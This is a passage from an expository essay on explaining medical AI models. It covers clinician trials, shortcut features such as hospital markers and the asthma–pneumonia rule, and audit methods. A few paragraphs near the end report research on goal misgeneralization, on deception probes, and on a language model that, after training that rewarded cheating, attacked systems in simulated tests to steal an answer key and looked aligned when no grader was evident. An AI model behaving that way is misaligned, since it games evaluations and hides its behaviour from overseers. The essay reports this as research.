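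Clinicians know that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia. To use that knowledge in the trial, they had to infer from a highlighted patch of bone that the model was responding to age, and then decide how much to discount its prediction. The trial does not show at which step they went wrong.

### Text that persuades when it is wrong

A written explanation is easier to follow than a heat map, but it can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how much the AI changed people's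 accuracy.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

GPT-4V wrote its explanations after a separate classifier had made the prediction, so they were plausible justifications rather than faithful accounts. For example, when the classifier misclassified a mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match. Such signs are often ambiguous, and people without medical training had no good way to check them.

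People who saw the text had the largest average gain, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone. But a gain in average accuracy doesn't show that they had judged the explanations well. Compared with the prediction alone, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the text raises average accuracy whenever

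4.8p > 6.5(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 58%. The AI in this study was right 83% of the time, so an explanation that merely made people more obedient would have raised their score.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease themselves. The AI's wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise. However, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise matters, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians.

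### Experts who distrusted a good model

Experts can also lose accuracy by ignoring a model that is more accurate than they are. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's predictions and 14.3 days with predictions and explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days.

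This model compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images, and the explanation shows the parts that matched. The four comparisons shown accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, so the explanation was fairly faithful. But when clinicians saw the explanation, six became more accurate and four became less accurate. One clinician, whose error grew by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at the predictions. Another objected that nobody can analyse the highlighted area by eye, "but maybe the algorithm can".

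Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations clashed with the clinicians' usual method of measuring the head and looking up the result on a growth chart. The clinicians' comments only partly support this. The clinician whose error grew most, by 4.6 days, had found the explanations interesting. The study had ten participants, so some of these changes may also be due to chance.

Larger studies give mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. Of these, 34 improved and 20 got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were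 added, but the further gain was not significant.

The clearest benefit comes from a study by Senoner and colleagues, cited in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. Radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the AI's output, and they were better at telling its correct outputs from its wrong ones. Because a lesion has a definite location, a radiologist can check whether the heat map points to it. Age and image quality have no single location in an image, which may be why heat maps helped less in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

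### Why people misjudge features

Müller and Klausing suggest that people replace a hard question, whether the AI should be using the background, with an easier one, whether the background matters for safety. The background doesn't affect safety, so they ignore it, even though its irrelevance is what should worry them. In earlier research by Müller, people rated a system lower for missing someone in danger than for missing someone who was safe, although they knew it was built only to detect people and could not assess danger.

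Prior beliefs also affect how people read an explanation. Müller found that people rate an AI's performance much higher when they agree with its decision. In the railway study, agreement also strengthened people's preference for pictures that matched in distance and direction. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may therefore examine an explanation of that diagnosis less critically. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* and the trials above do not test this directly. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found signs of over-reliance or confirmation bias in three of 11 studies of well-calibrated trust, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

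People can also invent a reason for almost any feature. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, who highlighted random words in reviews and presented them as predictive. Participants explained why these words mattered, and their explanations were all necessarily wrong.

People may also defer more to an AI if they see its answer before making their own judgement. Xu and colleagues had some people diagnose each case before seeing the AI's answer, and others after. They called participants "deferential" if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who saw text explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Xu and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which an early suggestion influences later judgements. But their measure also counts people who would have made the same mistakes without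 the AI, and the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

### Cues people use without knowing it

A model may use a feature that people consider irrelevant, and people may use such a feature themselves without realizing it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

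Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. When asked for a reason, they give a cause that seems likely, and they are sometimes right. This would explain why a radiologist might sincerely call a feature irrelevant and still be influenced by it.

Later critics thought this conclusion too broad. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that a person may be unable to notice an effect that appears only when researchers compare many people. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to, especially while they are still doing the task, and that errors arise when researchers ask them afterwards to explain their behavior. In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks offered another interpretation of the stocking study. If shoppers looked from left to right and kept the latest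 pair unless it seemed worse, they were right to say that they had judged quality, and position mattered only because it set the order in which they compared the pairs.

Even on the critics' account, asking people which features they consider relevant does not reliably show which ones affect them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* similarly argues that experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements, although we rely on them anyway.

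People can misjudge what features they use, and this complicates any comparison between a person and a model. Nicolson and colleagues asked clinicians to mark the regions and features they had used to estimate a fetus's age. If the model's heat map highlights something else, the two may really use different features, or the clinician may have used the highlighted region without realizing it. Asking the clinician again will not settle which is true, but changing the region in some of the images, as in a test of a model, would show whether the clinician's estimates depend on it. The estimates may not depend on it. For example, the ophthalmologists who could not tell men's eyes from women's were not using the blood vessels unconsciously, since they did no better than chance until someone taught them.

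### What experts know that the data leave out

People can have poor insight into their own judgements and still raise useful objections to a model. An expert often knows why a correlation exists, and the training data may not record the reason. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large collection of hospital records. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest.

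Suppose that 10% of patients die, and that a priest visits 60% of those who will die and 5% of those who will survive. The risk of death for a patient who has had a visit is then

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 57%

If the hospital starts offering a visit to every patient, the risk for a visited patient falls to 10%, but the model has learned to treat a visit as a sign of much higher risk. Staff could foresee this without new data, because they know that people usually call a priest when a patient already seems to be dying. The records all predate the new policy, so a test on held-out records would not expose the problem. The doctors who distrusted the asthma rule in the pneumonia model had the same kind of knowledge.

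People who object in this way name a cause and predict when the correlation will fail, so others can check their objections. But the clinician who stopped looking at the predictions of fetal age gave no reason to think the model was wrong.

Causal knowledge can be mistaken, as it may have been when researchers attributed Black patients' extra knee pain to causes outside the knee. Such knowledge also helps only when people can tell what the feature is. A priest's visit appears by name in the records, but the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues had to recognize a patient's age in a coloured patch on an X-ray.

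## Whether an unintuitive feature is evidence of misalignment

People who decide that a model is faulty because it uses an odd feature are relying on an argument like this one:

1. The explanation of the model is faithful.
2. It shows that the model relies on a feature that people judge irrelevant.
3. What people judge irrelevant is irrelevant to the task.
4. A model that relies on an irrelevant feature has learned a different rule from the one its developers, or the people affected, want.
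5. Therefore the model is misaligned.

An auditor can check the first premise by changing the feature and the second by asking people. The third and fourth are harder to check, and each is sometimes false.

### One word with several meanings

The argument works only if "irrelevant" means the same thing throughout, but Bell and Wang found that researchers use at least four standards to judge whether a feature is spurious.

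If "irrelevant" means that a feature will stop being predictive in the settings where people use the model, the fourth premise is true, because nobody wants a model that fails. But the third premise is doubtful, because people are not good at recognizing which features are irrelevant in this sense. They rejected "fit" as a sign of a negative review, although it predicts well, and they overlooked the constant background in the railway pictures.

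If "unintuitive" instead means that no person would use the feature, people can judge fairly well which features are unintuitive, but using one isn't necessarily a fault. The knee-pain model, for example, was meant to find what the doctors' grade had missed.

If "irrelevant" means unrelated to what the model predicts, the kitchen scale is a counterexample to the fourth premise. The weight of the empty jar is unrelated to the amount of jam, but anyone weighing jam wants the scale to subtract it. If "irrelevant" means harmful, the fourth premise is true almost by definition, but people can find a feature odd without knowing whether it is harmful.

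Someone can therefore defend either premise by choosing a suitable meaning of "irrelevant", but none of the four meanings makes both premises true in general. The argument succeeds for the hospital marker, which is irrelevant under all four meanings. It also succeeds when an objector can explain why the feature will mislead the model, as hospital staff could with the priest's visits, but then the conclusion rests mainly on that explanation, and the feature's oddness adds little.

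### The opposite argument

A model can predict well for patients it has never seen and still rely on a shortcut, so accuracy alone doesn't show that people were wrong to call a feature irrelevant. Developers can argue that it does, because the feature must carry real information. This argument gives the right answer for "fit", but it would also have justified the pneumonia model's use of differences between hospitals. Testing at new hospitals can expose that shortcut, but probably not a model's reliance on chest drains.

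Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and trained again, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. This does not show that criminals have distinctive faces, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network had no information about. Durán compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions accurately but was wrong about how they move.

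A model can harm patients even when it predicts accurately from a feature that every doctor considers relevant. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predictions. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who benefited from it.

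In an invented example of what happens to the model's accuracy, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy doubles survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, from 20% to 40%, but makes no difference for those with slow-growing ones.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
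| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model looks better after the change because more of the patients it expected to do badly have died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature, the AUC never falls when a hospital reserves a treatment for patients with good predicted outcomes and the treatment harms nobody. In other settings, the AUC can fall because patients are doing better. If a hospital starts treating high-risk patients who were previously untreated, some of them will survive despite the model's prediction.

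### Reliability, faithfulness and the way the world works

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, identify a gap that affects both arguments. Scientists often want to know how a phenomenon works, such as what causes a disease. Reliability compares the model's outputs with what happens in the world, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, but neither compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin therefore argue, using three cases, that the two checks cannot by themselves establish how the phenomenon works, even with perfect scores.

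In the simplest case, the model relies on a confounder that doesn't predict the outcome elsewhere. For example, the COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues tested relied on markers on the scans. The heat maps highlighted these markers in the same way as cloudy lungs. People had to know what radiologists look for and where the scans came from to tell which was a real sign of disease.

A confounder is harder to detect if it holds in every population that anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest the patient's position as a possible example. If sick patients always lie one way and healthy patients another, a model that uses the lungs and a model that uses the position will give the same answer for every patient, so their test results will be identical. Adding another hospital exposes the confounder only if position doesn't match illness in the same way there.

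A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would settle the question, but no such patient appears in this case. Researchers could edit signs of disease into an image while keeping the position fixed, or look for a ward that positions all patients the same way. Either approach requires knowledge about the disease or the patients that the two checks cannot provide.

In the last case, there is no confounder and the model is right for every possible input, but it may still work differently from the phenomenon. Suppose a shop assistant stacks cans in rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to n. One model finds the total by adding up the rows, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both give 55 for ten rows, and they agree for every other number too. A faithful explanation of the second model describes a multiplication and a halving, neither of which happened in the shop, so someone who took it as an account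 of how the pile grew would be wrong. Someone who treated an explanation of the first model the same way would be right only by luck, because both people have a perfect predictor and a faithful explanation.

One reply is that developers can build causal knowledge into the model, for example by allowing it to use only the lungs. A faithful explanation would then describe something true about the disease. Oh and Jin accept this, but point out that the developers supplied the knowledge when they designed the model, so neither check revealed it. The restriction also doesn't determine how the model gets from the lungs to a diagnosis, which may be quite different from how the disease produces its signs. Developers could specify every detail of that process, but then they would learn nothing about it from the model.

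This conclusion still allows people to learn from models, since Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis if other evidence supports it. The researchers who compared men's and women's eyes got such evidence by measuring new photographs. The argument also depends on a narrow view of reliability, in which outputs only have to agree with outcomes on the cases that researchers happen to collect. An experiment that assigned patients' positions at random would also compare outputs with outcomes, and it would expose the model that uses position, but someone would first have to suspect that position mattered.

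### Uses for which correct predictions are enough

Some users do not need to understand the phenomenon a model predicts. Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that is right most of the time, even if they cannot see how it works. Oh and Jin agree when the claim is only a prediction. For instance, a hospital forecasting how many beds it will need can let a model use portable scanners as a sign of serious illness, as long as the sign remains reliable.

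For Durán, an algorithm's reliability depends on its track record, on whether it incorporates accepted scientific knowledge, and on whether other experts have tested and debated its results. The face classifier fails this standard because a good track record alone is not enough. Expert knowledge is part of what makes an algorithm reliable, so reliabilism still depends partly on human judgement, and a well-founded objection to a feature counts against the algorithm's reliability. Durán does not say how to weigh such an objection against a high test score.

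*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what should happen when a doctor and a model disagree. Reliabilism seems to imply that the doctor should defer to the model if it is more reliable, but the article concludes that the theory cannot currently resolve such disagreements. One difficulty is that a model can be more reliable on average and still be wrong about a particular patient, such as one whose scan has another hospital's marker.

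### How much an odd feature proves

An odd feature can be evidence of a shortcut without proving that there is one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of models rely on a shortcut. Faithful explanations show an odd feature in 60% of the models with a shortcut and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 models, 20 have a shortcut, and 12 of these look odd. The other 80 are sound, and 24 of these look odd. If a model looks odd, the probability that it has a shortcut is therefore

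12 / (12 + 24) = 1/3

The odd feature raises the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 33%, but the model is still more likely to be sound. If the explanation shows nothing odd, the probability falls to 8 / (8 + 56), or 12.5%. A one-in-three chance of a shortcut justifies testing a diagnostic model further but usually doesn't justify discarding it.

The result depends heavily on how often sound models look odd. The same finding would raise the probability to 75% if only 5% of sound models looked odd, but would leave it at 20% if 60% did. The real rates are unknown and probably differ between kinds of oddness. Heat maps that look like static are common for standard networks, so they are weak evidence of a shortcut. Reliance on a hospital marker is much stronger evidence, because people can see why a sound model would not need it.

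The starting probability matters too. An auditor who knows that the developers pooled scans from hospitals with very different rates of disease might start at 50%. With the original figures for odd features, finding one would then raise the probability to two thirds.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the case of the pneumonia model that linked asthma with a lower risk of death, both the model and the doctors were partly right. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the original project, which took place in the mid-1990s and aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk.

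Hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues attribute the patients' lower risk to that care. The rule therefore predicts outcomes correctly when patients receive the usual care, but if hospitals used it to decide who can stay at home, these patients could miss the care that made the prediction accurate.

Unlike in the radiotherapy example, this mistake could have become visible after deployment. If the hospital had sent patients with asthma home and more of them had died, their deaths would have contradicted the model's predictions.

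The project also tried neural networks, which were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma rule too, but they could correct the rule by changing one weight. They also knew several ways to repair the network, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous rules they could not see, for example about pregnant women.

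Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. Their new model adds up a separate, readable graph for each feature and for ten pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and it too had learned the asthma rule. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that had gone unnoticed in the earlier project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs investigation.

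Even if everyone agrees that the asthma rule is wrong, developers must still decide what should replace it. They can set the effect of asthma to zero or to a positive value they choose. But if nearly all of these patients received intensive care, developers cannot tell from the records how many would have died without it, so they need another source to estimate the correct size of the effect. Deleting asthma from a complex model may not work, because the model might infer it from wheezing, which is also in the records.

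The standard explanation for the rule is well known but uncertain, because Caruana and colleagues state it without testing it. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Because all the patients were in intensive care, admission to it cannot explain this difference, although age or earlier treatment might. *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* considers a biological explanation, that the inflammation involved in asthma helps the body fight infection. However, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, found that pneumonia patients with asthma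 died at a similar rate to other patients.

If asthma does protect people somewhat, the doctors were partly wrong about the cause of the pattern. They would still have been right to keep these patients in hospital, because nobody had shown that it was safe to send them home.

### A learned rule and a goal

The asthma model had learned a rule that was wrong for its intended use, so it was misaligned in the sense used here. Many researchers use the word more narrowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The asthma model returned a risk score and did not choose actions to achieve a goal. Finding that its score depends on asthma, or that another classifier's score depends on a hospital marker, is therefore not evidence of an unwanted goal.

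But shortcuts and unwanted goals can arise in similar ways. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to play the video game CoinRun, where the goal is to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the model generally ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward, just as the lungs and the source of the scan had both predicted the label in the early COVID-19 data. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

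Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills but seemed to use them for the wrong purpose. They say it is hard to separate failures of skill from failures of purpose in a classifier. An agent that dodges every obstacle on its way to the wrong place is clearly skilful, but a classifier gives only an answer, and either kind of failure could make it wrong.

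Even for an agent, an explanation would not be enough to identify its goal. Suppose a heat map highlighted the wall at the end of each CoinRun level. The agent might be trying to reach the wall, or it might be moving right and using the wall to judge its position. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that "move right" described its behaviour better than "move to the wall".

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask for similar care in research on humanlike misbehaviour such as deception. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, evidence of the effects on people or systems, and evidence of why the model does it. To support claims about intentions or goals, researchers need evidence of why, which they get by changing the suspected cause and ruling out other explanations. Correlations inside the model are not enough. They tested probes that earlier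 researchers had built to detect deception, and the probes often flagged a model that was only being sarcastic or translating a deceptive line.

By this standard, erasing a marker provides causal evidence that a classifier uses that feature, but not evidence of a goal. An agent could also pursue an unwanted goal using only features that people consider sensible, such as the positions of obstacles and enemies, so an explanation that shows nothing odd does not rule out such a goal.

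Researchers disagree about how serious unwanted goals are in practice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the known examples of goal misgeneralization fall far short of catastrophe and that many come from very simple systems. But in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found that a large language model trained on tasks that rewarded cheating later attacked outside computer systems in simulated tests to steal an answer key. The same model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader.

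## How an auditor can tell the cases apart

An auditor who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a model relies on a shortcut needs more evidence. Some tests take minutes and others take years, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones, which sometimes provide enough evidence to decide.

### Changing the feature

The auditor first checks whether changing the feature changes the model's output. If it doesn't, and no other cue is compensating, the explanation is wrong. Erasing a marker for this test takes minutes, but altering a faint texture may require an image generator that takes weeks to train.

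This test shows that the model relies on whatever the auditor changed, which may be several things at once. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports such a test on RETFound, a general-purpose model for photographs of the retina. The researchers left the blood vessels and optic disc alone and evened out or suppressed the colour, contrast and brightness of everything else. Accuracy fell substantially from 0.806. The altered region contains signs of disease, but also pigmentation, reflections and traces of the camera, so an auditor cannot tell from the drop which of these the model had been using. Narrower edits can separate them, and the researchers also tried painting over only the lesions.

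### Tracing the feature through the data

The auditor then counts how often the feature appears with each label, separately for each hospital, department, scanner and year. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, some of which have a faint band across the top.

| | Scans with the band | Of these, sick | Scans without the band | Of these, sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 600 | 240 (40%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
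| Hospital B | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Both | 700 | 245 (35%) | 1,300 | 205 (16%) |

In the pooled data, patients whose scans have the band are about twice as likely to be sick. Within each hospital the band makes no difference, so the hospital is the confounder.

An auditor can check whether the link between a feature and a diagnosis holds within each hospital and for each scanner. This is easy if the records list both, but the check fails if nobody recorded the confounder. A link that holds within every hospital can also come from treatment, as when a model detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it, so the auditor should ask staff what happens to patients before a scan.

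Developers can rule out some confounders in advance. When Delavari and colleagues trained their network to tell men's eyes from women's, they excluded all diseased eyes, so the network could not use differences in how often men and women get eye diseases. The men and women in their two later samples were also similar in age.

### Separating the feature from the label

A shortcut fails when the feature no longer correlates with the label, and auditors usually check for this by testing the model at a new hospital. The main difficulty is obtaining labeled data from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

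A sound model can also fail this test. At a new eye hospital, the sex classifier in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* correctly classified 85.4% of healthy eyes, close to its accuracy on photographs from its original source, but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from the diseased eyes, not from a cue missing at the new hospital.

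A model can also pass while relying on a shortcut that works at the new hospital. The auditor should therefore measure accuracy separately on patients for whom the feature and the label disagree, such as sick patients without the marker and healthy patients with it. If these make up 2% of the patients, a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only two percentage points of overall accuracy.

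If there are no such patients, the auditor may be able to create the deciding case by photographing the same person with two cameras, which changes the camera's traces but not the disease. This can be cheaper than collecting data from another hospital, but the auditor has to suspect the camera first.

### Training other models

The feature may be a quirk of one network. To find out, the auditor can train networks with other designs, training methods or random starting values and see whether they use the same feature. This is a form of triangulation, which means comparing results from methods with different weaknesses. Training the extra networks multiplies the compute needed and requires the training data, which outside auditors may not have.

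If only one of the compared networks uses the feature, the auditor has some reason to suspect an accident of training. If all of them use it, the pattern is probably in the data, but it may still be a shortcut. Any network trained on the pooled pneumonia scans could learn to recognize the hospital, so at least one comparison network should be trained on scans from other hospitals.

Explanations of several networks can highlight the same region of an image without showing which property of that region matters. This happened with networks that tell men's eyes from women's. Delavari and colleagues report that Poplin's heat maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%. Explanations of later networks also highlighted the disc, the vessels or the macula, the central part of the retina. But the developers of one later network said they had not yet found which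 features of the disc and the macula differed between men and women.

An auditor can also triangulate with measurements that don't involve a network. Yamashita and colleagues compared about 40 measurements of men's and women's retinas, and a combination of them identified sex with 77.9% accuracy. However, they did not correct for the number of tests, and 40 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false discoveries even if the sexes did not differ.

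### Looking for a mechanism

An independent experiment can show why a feature should predict the label. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Parameters and Diseases From Ophthalmic Imaging* describes models by Xiao and colleagues that detected liver disease from photographs of the eye. Visualizations highlighted the whites of the eyes, which turn yellow when a damaged liver lets the pigment bilirubin build up. They also highlighted the colour and structure of the iris, but there was no established explanation for why these would predict liver disease.

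Iris colour is largely inherited, so it could reflect a patient's ancestry rather than the state of the liver. Photographing the same patients as their disease progressed would distinguish these explanations, because their ancestry would not change. But such a study could take years. It could also find a real effect too small to explain the model's performance, so researchers should predict the size of the effect beforehand.

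### Deciding whether the model may use the feature

None of these tests shows whether using the feature is acceptable. That depends on the law and on the people the model affects.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* sets out the STANDING Together recommendations of December 2024, a consensus among contributors rather than binding regulation. One recommendation is that developers report whether and how they used relevant patient attributes, such as sex, at any stage. An attribute may serve as a predictor, a proxy for something else or the label itself. The recommendation includes implicit use, so it would cover a model that infers sex from an image without receiving it as an input. Reporting the use lets others examine the assumptions behind it, but someone still has to decide whether the use is justified.

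This step needs little computing but takes time, because the people affected should have a say. It fails when the auditor does not realize that a seemingly harmless feature stands in for a forbidden one.

### Eyeliner, X-ray exposure and pale eyelids

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, audited classifiers for eight tasks. Doctors can do some of these tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but aren't trained to do others, such as judging blood sugar from a photograph of the eye.

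For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to reproduce images without changing the classifier's output, so the generator had to represent whatever the classifier used. The generator describes an image with a list of numbers s, each of which tends to control one visual attribute. The researchers changed one number at a time and recorded

Δₖ = C(G(s + dσₖeₖ)) − C(G(s))

G turns the list into an image, C is the classifier's output, σₖ is the standard deviation of the kth number, d is a fixed multiple, and eₖ indicates that only the kth number changes. They ranked attributes by how often each moved the output by more than 0.15, and dropped those that moved it in opposite directions.

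A panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and clinical specialists then looked at each attribute. An ophthalmologist advised on the eye images and a chest radiologist on the X-rays. The specialists described what was changing, and the whole panel discussed why the classifier might use it. The table gives one attribute per task. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

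| Task | Image | AUC | Attribute that raised the score | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Front of eye | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| HbA1c of 9% or more | Front of eye | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly new |
| Low haemoglobin | Front of eye | 0.791 | Thicker eyeliner | Probable confounding |
| Male sex | Retina | 0.939 | More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina | Opposite of earlier findings |
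| Smoking | Retina | 0.708 | Wider veins | Known sign |
| High blood pressure | Retina | 0.778 | Narrower small arteries | Known sign |
| Abnormal scan | Chest X-ray | 0.969 | Enlarged left ventricle | Known sign |
| Black race | Chest X-ray | 0.961 | Lower collarbones | Probable confounding |

The eyeliner example shows how an auditor can trace a confounder. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner went with higher scores for both "female" and low haemoglobin. Women wear more makeup than men and more often have low haemoglobin, so sex links makeup to low haemoglobin. Along with this shortcut, the classifier had learned a known medical sign of low haemoglobin, less prominent vessels in the membrane that covers the white of the eye. Known signs are a useful check on the method, because it found them without anyone specifying them.

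Photographing the same women with and without eyeliner would show how much eyeliner affects the model's output. Lang and colleagues cite an experiment that instead changed people's haemoglobin while their sex and habits stayed the same. It tested a different model, which estimates haemoglobin from photographs of the retina. Researchers photographed 14 volunteers before they gave blood and again two or three days later, when their haemoglobin should have fallen by about 1 gram per decilitre. The model's estimate fell by 0.51 on average, so it could not have relied only on fixed traits such as sex. However, there was no control group, so something else may have changed between visits.

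The chest X-ray classifier was also sensitive to exposure. The panel suspected that this came from portable scans, which vary more in exposure and often show sicker patients. Lang and colleagues link abnormality to underexposed X-rays in their abstract but to overexposed, darker ones in their results. An auditor could settle which is right by raising and lowering the exposure of ordinary scans.

Tracing the data corrected the panel's reasonable expectation about collarbones. Collarbones look higher on bedside scans, and Black patients are more often in hospital, so the panel expected higher collarbones to raise the score for Black race, but they lowered it. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a blog post with the same title as the study, report that racial proportions in this dataset differed between bedside and standing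 scans in the direction that matched the classifier. Bedside scans included relatively more White patients than standing scans did.

The classifier also treated a grey ring around the cornea as a sign of lower HbA1c, even though both the ring and high HbA1c become more common with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

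The social scientists' contribution shows most clearly in how the panel interpreted bones that stood out more in X-rays of Black patients. A purely clinical panel might have noted only that average bone density differs between racial groups. This panel added that the difference could come from nutrition or environment, and declined to call it biological.

No published study seems to have confirmed any of the possible new signs since. The panel suggested that pale eyelid margins might reflect disease of the meibomian glands, which help keep tears from drying, but it also listed makeup, medicines and irritants as possible causes. In the Endocrine Society's *Loss of gland in eyelids may be a biomarker* (2020), the researcher Gloria Wu reports that loss of these glands was more common with higher HbA1c. This supports the proposed mechanism only weakly. According to Healio's *eyelid selfies can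 warn of elevated glucose levels with dry eye* (2020), the study compared 60 patients with diabetes, whose average age was 65, with 60 patients without it, whose average age was 54. Their HbA1c levels were 6% and 5.7%, far below the 9% the classifier was meant to detect, and the researchers measured gland loss in infrared images rather than paleness.

The eyelid sign also comes from the weakest of the eight classifiers. Its AUC was 0.702, although Lang and colleagues say they chose classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more. In November 2025, the review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* still described their method as a source of hypotheses, not a way to establish causes.

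The method also needs a lot of data and computing power, and it works best on images taken in a standard way. It sometimes produced changes that the experts could see but not describe.

### Five skin-cancer classifiers

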